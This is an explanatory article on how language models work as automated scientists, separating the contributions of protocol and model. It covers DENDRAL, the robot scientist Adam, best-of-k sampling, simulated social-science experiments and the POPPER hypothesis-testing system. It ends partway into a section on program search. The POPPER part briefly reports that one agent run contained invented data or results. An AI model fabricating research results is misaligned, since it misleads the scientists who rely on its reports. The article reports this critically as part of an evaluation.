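# Language models as automated scientists: what the protocol contributes and what the model contributes

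## How a language model does research, and why protocol and model are hard to tell apart

Automated science is the use of machines for research tasks that scientists otherwise do themselves, such as proposing explanations, choosing experiments or interpreting data. Most systems researchers now build for this contain a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Such a model can write prose, computer code and commands for other programs, so it can be used in nearly every step of a study. When one of these systems finds something new, the reason may be that the model is good at science, or that the system's builders narrowed the problem so far that a much weaker model would have done as well.

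### The research loop

Textbooks describe research as a loop. A scientist asks a question, states a hypothesis (an answer that could turn out false), runs an experiment whose outcome depends on whether the hypothesis is true, analyses the result, and revises or drops the hypothesis.

A common exercise in school chemistry is to identify the metal in a dissolved salt. If a few drops of hydrochloric acid produce a white solid, the metal could be silver or lead. Heating the tube shows which, because lead chloride dissolves in hot water and silver chloride does not. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of exercise for language models. The model receives a text description of the task and the available actions (add a reagent, heat, centrifuge, measure the pH and so on), and it replies with text naming an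 action. Ordinary software carries out the action in the simulation, adds the observation to a running record and sends the record back to the model for its next move. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a fixed limit on steps. The model has no other memory of the experiment, so it cannot use anything the software leaves out of the record.

The *base model* is the trained language model without the software around it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is a base model, and the chat window where customers type to it is not part of it. The software around the model is the *scaffold*, which many papers call the harness. It prompts the model, passes it tools and results, and controls when the model stops. Programmers who let a model edit and run files on their computers through Claude Code or Codex are using a scaffold.

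A *protocol* is the set of steps and limits that people fix in advance. It may prescribe the analysis, the allowed experiments or the form of a hypothesis. For instance, it may require every hypothesis to be a structural causal model, a set of statements about which variable affects which. Some protocols include a *template*, which is working experiment code that people wrote and the system modifies. Protocol and scaffold overlap because the scaffold often enforces the protocol.

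An *automatic score* is a grade that a program gives a result without human judgment, as the checker in a sudoku app does. A *held-out test* uses data or problems that researchers keep out of the search and use only to check its result. Systems that use a visible score to guide their search need such a test. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that try to improve machine-learning methods, found that extra search could raise the scores available during the search while lowering performance in settings kept out of it. An *ablation* removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributed.

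### From written rules to learned ability

In 1965 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem for studying hypothesis formation, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested working out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules with a beam of electrons and sorts the fragments by mass. The chemist must then guess which molecule would produce those fragments.

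Their program, DENDRAL, did this in three stages (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993). A planner inferred constraints from the data, such as a group of atoms that had to be present. A generator listed every arrangement of atoms that the constraints and the rules of chemical bonding allowed, each exactly once. A tester predicted each candidate's spectrum and rejected those that did not match the measured spectrum. In one demonstration of the generator, ten pieces of information about a compound with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O left 47 possible structures, and a chemist would then use judgment to choose among them.

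The chemistry in DENDRAL came from chemists. Alan Duffield, from the Stanford laboratory of the mass spectrometrist Carl Djerassi, worked almost daily with Bruce Buchanan to turn expertise into rules. Every hypothesis was written as a graph of atoms joined by bonds, which Lindsay and colleagues call an important limit on where the method applies. They also stress that the problem was narrow and had a clear measure of success. Because the rules can be read, anyone can tell who contributed what.

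The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University built and whose first discoveries were published in 2009, added physical experiments. It looked for the genes behind "orphan" enzymes in baker's yeast, which the yeast must have but whose genes nobody has identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the cycle. The software picked an orphan enzyme from a logical model of yeast metabolism, looked up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms, and searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis that a particular gene encodes the enzyme. From the metabolic model, the software then deduced which nutrients should change the growth of a yeast strain lacking that gene. Adam used robot arms to grow many copies of that strain and of normal yeast, with and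 without the nutrient, and a statistical program compared the growth curves. A typical experiment ran for four days, and Adam could start up to a thousand a day.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them. It also reached a wrong conclusion. The growth data fitted the hypothesis that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, but that gene helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam could not consider this alternative because its metabolic model, which biologists had helped to build, could not represent that kind of regulation. According to the University of Cambridge (2009), biologists had also designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions.

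Language models replaced the hand-written rules with ability learned from text. Nobody has to write a rule for how lead chloride behaves in hot water, and the same model that identifies metals can plan a drug synthesis or write a simulation. But as Ríos-García and colleagues point out, researchers could inspect every inference DENDRAL made, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from statistical regularities that nobody can read off as rules. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what the model contributed to a result.

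### The identification problem

A strong model in a loose protocol may make the same discovery as a weak model in a tight one, so one success by one system is not enough to tell how much the model and the protocol each contributed.

Researchers met this difficulty well before language models. In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM used a large body of heuristics (rules of thumb about which ideas to pursue) to arrive at prime numbers and several mathematical conjectures. A good part of this success came from AM's notation rather than from the heuristics, which had seemed responsible for it. This became clear only when Lenat applied the same method to another domain, the discovery of new heuristics, and found progress much harder. Lenat (1983) pointed to the programming language LISP, whose designer had built in ties to the foundations of mathematics, and Lenat and Brown concluded in *Why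 AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the way a program represents its concepts is crucial.

Three kinds of comparison can separate the protocol's contribution from the model's. One keeps the protocol and scaffold fixed and changes the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, gives an example from software repair. In the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49.0% of the faults and the later Claude Opus 4 fixed 73.2%. The difference comes from the models, at least in that scaffold.

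Researchers can also keep the model and change the scaffold, the software around it. On a harder test of software repair, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models in the standard scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use such figures in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* to argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model when the models are of similar strength.

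The cleanest early example of this comparison did not involve a language model. King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, tested a forerunner of Adam on yeast genes whose functions biologists already knew. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* explains that eight yeast strains and nine nutrients, used singly or in pairs, made 360 possible experiments, and that the robot could run at most five rounds. The team changed only the rule for choosing the next experiment, so any difference in cost came from that rule. The intelligent rule cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

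Changing the procedure may also change what a model does without improving what it finds. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) tests models by having them explore an artificial universe. When a scaffold required attempts at falsification, the number of runs in which the model requested no interventions fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39. The discovery score rose by about a quarter of a unit, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

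The remaining comparison moves model and protocol together across domains. It is needed because the two interact. Write B(M, H) for the score of model M in scaffold H. Over a full grid of models and scaffolds, the variance of the scores splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(B) = \mathrm{Var}_M\big[\mathbb{E}_H B\big] + \mathrm{Var}_H\big[\mathbb{E}_M B\big] + \text{interaction}$$

The first term measures how far models differ once one averages over scaffolds, and the second how far scaffolds differ once one averages over models. The interaction is what remains: the extent to which a scaffold helps some models and hinders others. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SciWorkBench*, ran four models in two scaffolds on 98 research tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, with these mean scores out of 100:

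| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

The choice of scaffold changes a single model's score by up to 15 points, but the difference almost disappears when scores are averaged over the four models, at 37.1 for one scaffold and 37.2 for the other. Results also vary by subject. Seed2.1 Pro did better with Codex in biology and chemistry and with Claude Code in physics, and among all 13 pairings in the study, a different one led in each of the three subject groups.

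Other studies find much weaker effects of the scaffold. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports no consistent difference between scaffolds around the same model, and a positive trend toward newer models, across 70 automated research campaigns with 14 pairings of model and scaffold. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the base model's reasoning ability and 1.5% to the scaffold. Some of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds each team compared, because shares of variance always depend on that choice. Ríos-García and colleagues compared three models of quite different ability in two scaffolds that differed mainly in how the model expresses its actions, which makes the model's share larger.

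### What makes a domain complex

"Complex" is too loose a word for comparing mathematics with cell biology. Four properties that researchers can measure do better.

*Task scope* is how many possibilities a task leaves open within one domain. The easiest version of the metal exercise has three to five candidate ions with distinct chemistry, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. *Epistemic demand* is how much a task requires forming, testing and revising hypotheses. It is higher for identifying an unknown compound, which requires deciding what to rule out next, than for running a molecular simulation, which is laborious but follows known steps. Ríos-García and colleagues varied both properties and found that success fell as scope widened and fell more steeply as epistemic demand rose. Their best pairings scored close to full marks on guided simulation tasks but below 60%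 on the broadest version of the metal exercise. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, though the order of difficulty may well persist.

The third property is how much time and computation an experiment takes, and how noisy its results are. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, compare how quickly a system can learn that it was wrong. A proof checker accepts a mathematical argument or returns a detailed error within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation on a candidate material takes hours and gives only a proxy for its stability, and an attempt to make the material can take months and leave a result that still needs interpreting. Noisy experiments also have to be repeated, which is why Adam grew each strain many times. When each trial takes a lot of time or computation, choosing trials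 well becomes a separate skill. *MLS-Bench* gave five agents a limited budget of computation to divide among experiments. Only GPT-5.4 improved its result, and it used little of the budget.

The last factor is whether the work can be scored automatically. A script can grade a calculation with one right answer, but it works less well for grading a judgment about whether messy data support a conclusion, where several approaches are valid. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, grade the work against criteria written by experts. This scales well, but it replaces a fixed test with another model's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex was also one of the systems being graded, and it finished first, by 57.38 to 57.31. The graders were not shown which model had produced which work, but the margin is too small to support a ranking.

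These properties don't necessarily increase together. A famous open conjecture is extremely hard to prove, but a computer can check a formal proof of it with little compute and no noise.

### Many attempts against one clever procedure

A cheap and reliable score makes a very simple strategy possible. *Best-of-k sampling* means drawing k independent attempts from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose a single attempt at a problem succeeds 5% of the time. It fails with probability 0.95, so fifteen independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46, and at least one succeeds about 54% of the time. In general the chance of at least one success is

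$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

where p is the chance for a single attempt. With 45 attempts it reaches 90%. The model has not improved at all.

Any elaborate procedure must therefore beat the same number of plain attempts. If a system of planners, critics and revisers calls the model fifteen times per problem and solves half the problems, the fair comparison is with the 54% solved in fifteen plain attempts, not with the 5% solved in one, which would make the system look like a tenfold gain.

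The formula assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt, which is easy with a proof checker and hard with a research idea. It also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success on every problem. If a model averages 5% because it always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others, fifteen attempts still yield 5%. A high chance of at least one success also does not make a model reliable. The chance that all k attempts succeed is pᵏ, which is about 6% for four attempts by a model that is right half the time.

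Some apparent gains have disappeared in comparisons with plain attempts. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), which tests how well models think up research ideas, tried an elaborate procedure that raised the score by 0.245 over a single run. Keeping the best of three plain runs took the same number of model calls and raised the score by 0.79. The procedure did significantly worse than plain resampling on three of four base models and tied on the fourth. However, the benchmark's own grader picked the best plain run, an advantage a working scientist would not have. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known methods in which a model criticises its own answer and tries again, also did worse than repeated sampling with equal compute. The models in that experiment were small by current standards, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and larger models may make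 better use of their own criticism.

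## Protocols that fix the hypothesis and the test

In two research systems from 2024 and 2025, people settled most of a study before a language model contributed anything. In one, they fixed the form of the hypothesis, which determines the experiment and analysis. In the other, they fixed the statistical rule for accepting a hypothesis and left the choice of tests to the model.

### Structural causal models

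A hypothesis in ordinary language often leaves it unclear how the causes are related. For example, a hypothesis might be that a buyer's budget and a seller's attachment to a mug affect whether the two reach a deal. Budget and attachment could act separately, or the buyer could notice how fond the seller is of the mug and decide to spend more, so that attachment works partly through the budget.

A *structural causal model* removes the ambiguity by giving one equation for each variable that has causes in the model. If budget and attachment act separately, the model is

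$$\text{Deal} = \beta_1\,\text{Budget} + \beta_2\,\text{Attachment} + \varepsilon.$$

Each β is the change in the outcome when that cause rises by one unit and the other stays the same, and ε stands for all other influences. If attachment also changes the budget, the model needs a further equation:

$$\text{Budget} = \beta_0\,\text{Attachment} + \eta.$$

Researchers often draw such a model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

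*Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) presents a system in which every hypothesis takes this form. The system ran on GPT-4, which was OpenAI's flagship model at the time and is now several generations old. GPT-4 also simulated the people in the experiments.

### From a phrase to a fitted equation

For one study, the only input was the phrase "two people bargaining over a mug". The software holds more than 50 prompts that the researchers wrote in advance, each with a blank for the scenario. GPT-4 named a buyer and a seller when prompted to identify the people in the scenario. When prompted for an outcome and a way to measure it, GPT-4 chose whether a deal occurs, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. It then proposed three causes: the buyer's budget, the seller's minimum acceptable price and the seller's feelings of love towards the mug. The software drew an arrow from each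 cause to the outcome, which completed the hypothesis.

An experiment has to vary a cause to measure its effect, so GPT-4 listed nine budgets and nine minimum prices, all between $3 and $25, and five levels of attachment from none to extreme. The software ran one conversation for each of the 405 combinations (9 × 9 × 5). Separate copies of GPT-4 played the buyer and the seller. Each copy's prompt contained a name, a role, a goal (such as selling at the highest possible price), a constraint (such as refusing offers below the minimum) and its assigned values.

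Language models produce text in turns, so the software also needs a speaking order. GPT-4 picks one from a menu of six, and here it let the buyer start and the two alternate. After each statement another copy of GPT-4, the coordinator, read the transcript and decided whether the conversation should go on, up to a limit of 20 statements. At the end the coordinator answered a survey question that GPT-4 had written before the experiment: did the buyer and seller explicitly agree on a price? Ordinary statistical software then fitted the equation to the 405 answers:

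$$\text{Deal} = 0.037\,\text{Budget} - 0.035\,\text{Minimum price} - 0.025\,\text{Love}$$

Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, each extra dollar in the seller's minimum lowered it by 3.5 points, and each step up in attachment lowered it by 2.5 points.

Once the causal graph exists, most of the later choices are settled. The causes determine what to vary, the outcome determines what to ask, and the equation specifies the analysis. Manning and colleagues say that without these constraints, the later steps would involve too many possible choices to automate.

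The protocol also restricts the graph. The system always proposes one outcome and gives each cause a direct, linear effect on it. It could not have proposed that attachment changes the budget, although a structural causal model can express this. GPT-4's main scientific contribution was a list of plausible causes with sensible values for each.

Fixing the graph before collecting data also prevents errors in the analysis. In the mug data, both the buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price affected how long the conversation lasted. An analyst who did not know how the data arose might add "a deal occurred" as another cause of the length. Both estimated effects then shrink towards zero, probably because the deal and the length of the conversation depend on each other. For a simulated bail hearing, a standard algorithm that searches data for causal graphs could not determine whether earlier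 convictions raise bail or bail raises earlier convictions. The software had set the number of convictions, so any effect must run from convictions to bail.

### What the simulations found

The researchers ran four scenarios, and in two of them chose the causes themselves.

| Scenario | Who chose the causes | Runs | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a mug | GPT-4 | 405 | Budget, minimum price and attachment all affected the chance of a deal |
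| Bail hearing for tax fraud | GPT-4 | 245 | Each earlier conviction added about $522 to bail; the judge's caseload had no clear effect, and the effect of remorse was borderline |
| Job interview for a lawyer | Researchers | 80 | Passing the bar exam raised the chance of an offer by 75 points; height and the interviewer's friendliness had no clear effect |
| Art auction with three bidders | Researchers | 343 | Each extra dollar in one bidder's budget raised the price by $0.29 to $0.35 |

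Manning and colleagues acknowledge that none of these results is counterintuitive. Some nearly follow from the instructions. In the mug experiment, the buyer's budget covers the seller's minimum in 45 of the 81 price combinations, or 56%, and the agents reached a deal in half of all runs. Agents that simply obeyed their price limits would produce much the same effects of budget and minimum price. The effect of attachment is more informative about behaviour, but it only just reached statistical significance. The effect of convictions on bail lost its significance when the analysis allowed the causes to interact.

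When the price in an auction rises openly and bidders know only their own budgets, economists predict that it will stop near the second-highest budget, where only one bidder remains. The simulated auction prices closely matched this prediction.

### Asking the model directly

The four experiments took about five hours and cost over $1,000. If GPT-4 could predict the results from a description of each experiment, running them would be unnecessary. The researchers tested this by giving GPT-4 the descriptions and asking for the results. This test ablates the main part of the protocol, because it removes the experiment and keeps the model.

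GPT-4 correctly predicted the direction of 10 of the 12 effects, and it was also right for 10 of the 12 about whether the effect would be statistically significant. It overestimated the size of 10 effects, and its predictions were on average 13.2 times the measured effects. That average is misleading because it depends on two effects in the job interview that were practically zero, those of height and friendliness, where GPT-4's guesses were 33 and 100 times too large. Without these two, the average ratio is about 2.5, and the median of all 12 is 1.9.

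GPT-4 also had to predict the final price in each auction from the three budgets. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual prices. Its square root gives a typical error in dollars.

| Source of the predicted price | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 8,628 | $93 |
| GPT-4 with the fitted causal model | 1,505 | $39 |
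| The fitted equation alone | 725 | $27 |
| Auction theory | 128 | $11 |

Giving GPT-4 the fitted model, estimated each time without the auction being predicted, cut its squared error almost sixfold. Manning and colleagues conclude that experiments can bring out knowledge that a language model cannot state when asked. The other rows weaken this conclusion. GPT-4 alone did worse than guessing the average price every time, which would give an error of roughly 3,900. The fitted model was also more accurate alone than when GPT-4 used it, so in this task the useful information came from the experiment, and GPT-4's judgment made the predictions worse. A current model would very likely recognise the type of auction and name the second-highest budget at once, so the size of the gap is probably specific to models from 2024.

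The protocol also had a gap, because an equation that adds up three budgets cannot isolate the second-highest. When the researchers fitted a model with the second-highest budget as its only cause, it explained 97.7% of the variation in price. The main scientific step was identifying that variable, which economists had done decades earlier.

### Do simulated people behave like people?

The main objection to the method is that its subjects are language models too. The mug experiment measures how GPT-4 behaves when prompted to play a buyer or a seller. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) explains that such a simulation recovers a treatment's effect on the model's answers, which may differ from its effect on people.

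Simulated subjects often get the direction of an effect right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the largest comparison, by Cui and colleagues, in which language models repeated 156 published studies. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulation that finds effects nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings, since journals mostly publish positive ones. Agreement was lower for interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a rate of 46% to 63% for GPT-4. On socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, the rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42%. Simulations predict the size of an effect less reliably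 than its direction. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recovered the direction of human responses in three foreign-policy experiments but warns that simulations can misjudge the size.

A harder test is to predict what people do rather than what they answer in a questionnaire. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, simulated two field trials that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, one in rural Ghana and one in Sweden. Official records showed who had got vaccinated. Unmodified models mispredicted vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor had raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants held out for testing. Four models with extra training on related trials and surveys predicted changes of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

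GPT-4o came close, predicting 4.2 points. But its prediction was closer to the published estimate for the whole trial than to the figure for the test participants, and OpenAI trained it after the trial was published, so it may have reproduced the result from its training data. Training the other models on data from a fifth of the trial's participants brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. Their predicted effects still had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points across the five Swedish treatments, while predicting no effect for every treatment gave an error of 2.3 points.

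Simulation also weakens the main advantage of an experiment. Manning and colleagues argue that their estimates are unbiased because the software assigned the causes. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that changing the treatment in a prompt can also change what kind of person the model plays. For instance, the model might play a seller who is extremely attached to a mug as older or lonelier than one with no attachment, and the measured effect would then include the effects of age and loneliness. The estimates may accurately describe what the prompt does to GPT-4, but they do not isolate what attachment does to a given person. Specifying more of the person's traits in the prompt reduced the problem. Similarly, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated people changed their minds as real participants did only when the prompt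 gave them realistic starting opinions.

A more careful protocol can make simulated choices match human ones more closely. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) started with a game in which each player requests an amount of money and earns a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the opponent. They wrote prompts for different depths of strategic reasoning, an idea from behavioural economics, and chose the mix that best reproduced fewer than 200 human decisions. They then checked the mix on variants of the game. Months later they created 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. The chosen agents gave people's actual moves 1.54 times as much probability as unprompted agents did, and 1.38 times as much as the standard game-theoretic equilibrium did. Every agent ran on GPT-4o, so the gain over unprompted agents came from the theory and human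 data used to write and select the prompts.

That success was in one family of games, and there is no comparable result for bail hearings or job interviews. Simulated subjects are therefore most useful for deciding which experiments to run on people, a use that Hullman and colleagues also consider reasonable.

### Testing hypotheses with POPPER

In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) test hypotheses on real data rather than on simulated subjects. Their system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a scientific hypothesis but never prove it. POPPER receives a hypothesis in ordinary words, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2" (a signalling protein of the immune system), and returns a verdict of validated or not validated. Despite its name, the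 system supports a hypothesis by accumulating evidence against the *null hypothesis*, the claim that the relationship does not exist.

A language model acting as designer receives the hypothesis, the results of earlier tests and a description of the available data tables, but not the full data. It looks for a consequence that the data can contradict. For example, if ZAP70 has nothing to do with interleukin-2, its activity should not correlate across body tissues with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The designer criticises and revises its proposal. A separate prompt, the relevance checker, scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and the software discards low-scoring tests.

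Another agent carries out the test. It inspects the tables, chooses a statistical method, writes and runs the code, corrects errors and reports a *p-value*, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. For ZAP70, a test of physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1.0, the comparison across tissues gave 0.0088, a further test produced no result, and a test of rare genetic variants gave 0.00047.

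### Why the evidence is multiplied

Accepting a hypothesis as soon as one p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely with each added test. A single test of a true null has a 5% chance of a false positive, and three independent tests have a 14% chance of at least one. Classical methods for combining p-values usually require independent tests and a number of tests fixed in advance. POPPER meets neither requirement, because it designs each test based on the last one and stops when it has enough evidence.

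POPPER therefore converts p-values into *e-values*. An e-value is a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. It works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null at fair or worse odds: if the null is true, nobody can expect to make money, so a large payout is evidence against it. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, call a function that turns p-values into e-values a calibrator. POPPER uses

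$$e = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}, \qquad 0<\kappa<1.$$

If the null is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of e is

$$\int_0^1 \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}\,dp = 1.$$

With κ = 0.5 the formula becomes e = 0.5/√p. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.02:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
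| 3 | 0.02 | about 3.5 | about 44 |

The researcher chooses α, the highest acceptable false-positive rate, in advance. POPPER rejects the null when the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. In the example, it continues after the second test and stops after the third. Weak results count against the hypothesis because any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which lowers the product. A p-value of 1 halves it.

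The threshold works because of a simple fact about averages. Suppose the null is true and the product still reached 20 in more than 5% of cases. Those cases alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the average, but the average cannot exceed 1. In general, for the final product E,

$$P(E \ge 1/\alpha) \le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[E] \le \alpha.$$

Each new e-value averages at most 1 whatever the earlier tests showed, so the product also averages at most 1. Choosing when to stop does not change this, just as a gambler in a fair game cannot expect to profit by choosing when to leave.

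This also reduces sensitivity. With κ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, a single test can reject the null by itself only if its p-value is 0.000625 or less.

### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and biology. TargetVal consists of claims that a certain gene regulates one of two immune signals, interleukin-2 or interferon-gamma. The data for testing these claims comprised 22 tables and about 85 million records, and the correct answers came from an earlier laboratory screen that had switched genes on and off. To create false hypotheses, the team shuffled columns in the data to remove real relationships.

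With α = 0.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, POPPER accepted 10.3% of the false hypotheses on DiscoveryBench, 8.2% for interleukin-2 and 8.5% for interferon-gamma. Its *power*, the share of true hypotheses it accepted, was 63.8%, 58.0% and 59.1%. Ablations show which parts of the protocol kept the errors down:

| Version | False positives, DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
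|---|---|---|---|
| Full POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Classical combination of p-values (Fisher's method) | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| No relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

The error rates may be too favourable, because shuffling removes all relationships between the shuffled columns, including misleading ones. In real data, a gene that does not regulate interleukin-2 may still be active in the same tissues as genes that do, and this overlap can easily produce a false positive.

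The team also gave 18 of the interleukin-2 tasks to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, two tasks each. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to the participants', and it finished 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. But the comparison used only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could have detected only a very large difference in accuracy. Two of the nine participants described themselves as beginners in hypothesis testing.

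The best evidence for separating protocol from model comes from running the same protocol with five base models:

| Base model | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 9.6% | 73.0% | 38.5% |
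| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 65.4% | 33.6% |

All five models used the same formula and threshold, which should limit false positives to 10%, but on interleukin-2 the rate ranged from 3.1% to 78.0%. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted false hypotheses on interleukin-2 almost as often as true ones, so its verdicts provided very little information. The mathematics is correct, but the 10% limit is guaranteed only if the model supplies valid tests.

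### Which assumptions rest on the model

The proof requires a stopping rule that depends only on evidence already collected. Software can enforce this rule without the model by multiplying the e-values and stopping when the product reaches the threshold or the maximum number of tests has been run.

The proof also requires that if the main null is true, the null of every individual test is true as well. A model has to judge whether this holds, which is a question about biology or economics. This went wrong in one of POPPER's false positives. The designer proposed a reasonable test of whether the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2, but the agent running the test looked up genetic variants that affect RAB39A's own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It found a very strong association and reported a tiny p-value, but this didn't test whether RAB39A regulates interleukin-2. *Sound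 Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) cites this case and adds that POPPER has so far worked only on static databases, although its design would also allow new experiments.

The relevance checker is meant to catch tests that are irrelevant to the hypothesis, but it is also a language model. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while three of the researchers gave that rating to 77%. It also evaluates only the proposal, so it could not have caught the RAB39A error, which occurred when the agent carried out the test.

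Finally, each p-value must be valid given the data from earlier tests. Hiding the full data from the designer helps, because the designer then cannot choose a test to fit a striking pattern it has already seen. The software cannot guarantee the other requirements for validity. Two tests that use overlapping data may count the same chance pattern twice. The proof also assumes that the model's training was independent of the data, which is doubtful for public databases that many scientific papers discuss. The model must also choose a statistical method that suits the data. When Huang and colleagues had o1 classify 128 failed runs, the most common problem was misread p-values, at 35.9%, while tests that did not follow from the hypothesis made up 17.2%. Only one run contained invented data or results.

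Newer models still have difficulty with this last step. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu et al., 2026) tested models on 425 tasks based on real analyses from economics, biology and medicine. Given a question and a dataset, each model had to choose a method, compute a p-value and decide whether to reject the null. On the harder tasks, GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, made the right decision 58.3% of the time. It made the right decision with a p-value close to the experts' only 30.5% of the time. In one task it identified a few extreme points in a cancer dataset but still ran a linear regression, and it reported an association that those points had created. A rank-based method, which is less sensitive to extreme points, showed no significant association.

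One such error can defeat POPPER's safeguard. An invalid p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50, which passes the threshold of 20 without any other evidence. Better training can reduce the problem. Miao and colleagues trained a small 7-billion-parameter model on simulated statistical problems and raised its share of correct decisions on the harder tasks from 37.5% to 63.4%.

Even with valid p-values, the guarantee covers only one hypothesis at a time. Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and POPPER tests them with a power of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. It will accept 60 true hypotheses and 90 false ones, so most of the hypotheses it accepts will be false. Huang and colleagues warn of this and suggest a known method that combines the e-values of all the hypotheses to limit the expected share of false ones among those accepted. *Reliable Behavior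 Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) builds on this approach for a search that tests many hypotheses.

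## Program search with an automatic score

POPPER's statistics could not correct for a language model that ran the wrong test. This risk is much smaller for problems where a short program can check any proposed answer directly. Researchers can then let a model propose thousands of answers, most of them useless, and keep the ones that score well. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) work this way.

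### The score: 26 circles in a square

One problem is to fit 26 circles of any sizes, without overlaps, into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

A person writes the scoring program. It receives a centre (x, y) and a radius r for each circle and checks that the circle lies inside the square:

$$r \le x \le 1-r, \qquad r \le y \le 1-r.$$

It also checks that the distance between the centres of each pair of circles is at least the sum of the two radii. That makes 4 × 26 + 325 = 429 conditions. If all hold, the score is the sum of all the radii. Otherwise, the program rejects the answer.

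A simple packing has 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a 5 × 5 grid, plus a small circle in one of the gaps. The centre of a gap is 0.1√2 ≈ 0.141 from the four nearest centres, so the small circle can have a radius of 0.041, and the radii sum to 2.541. The best known packing is irregular and reaches 2.635983, less than 4% more.

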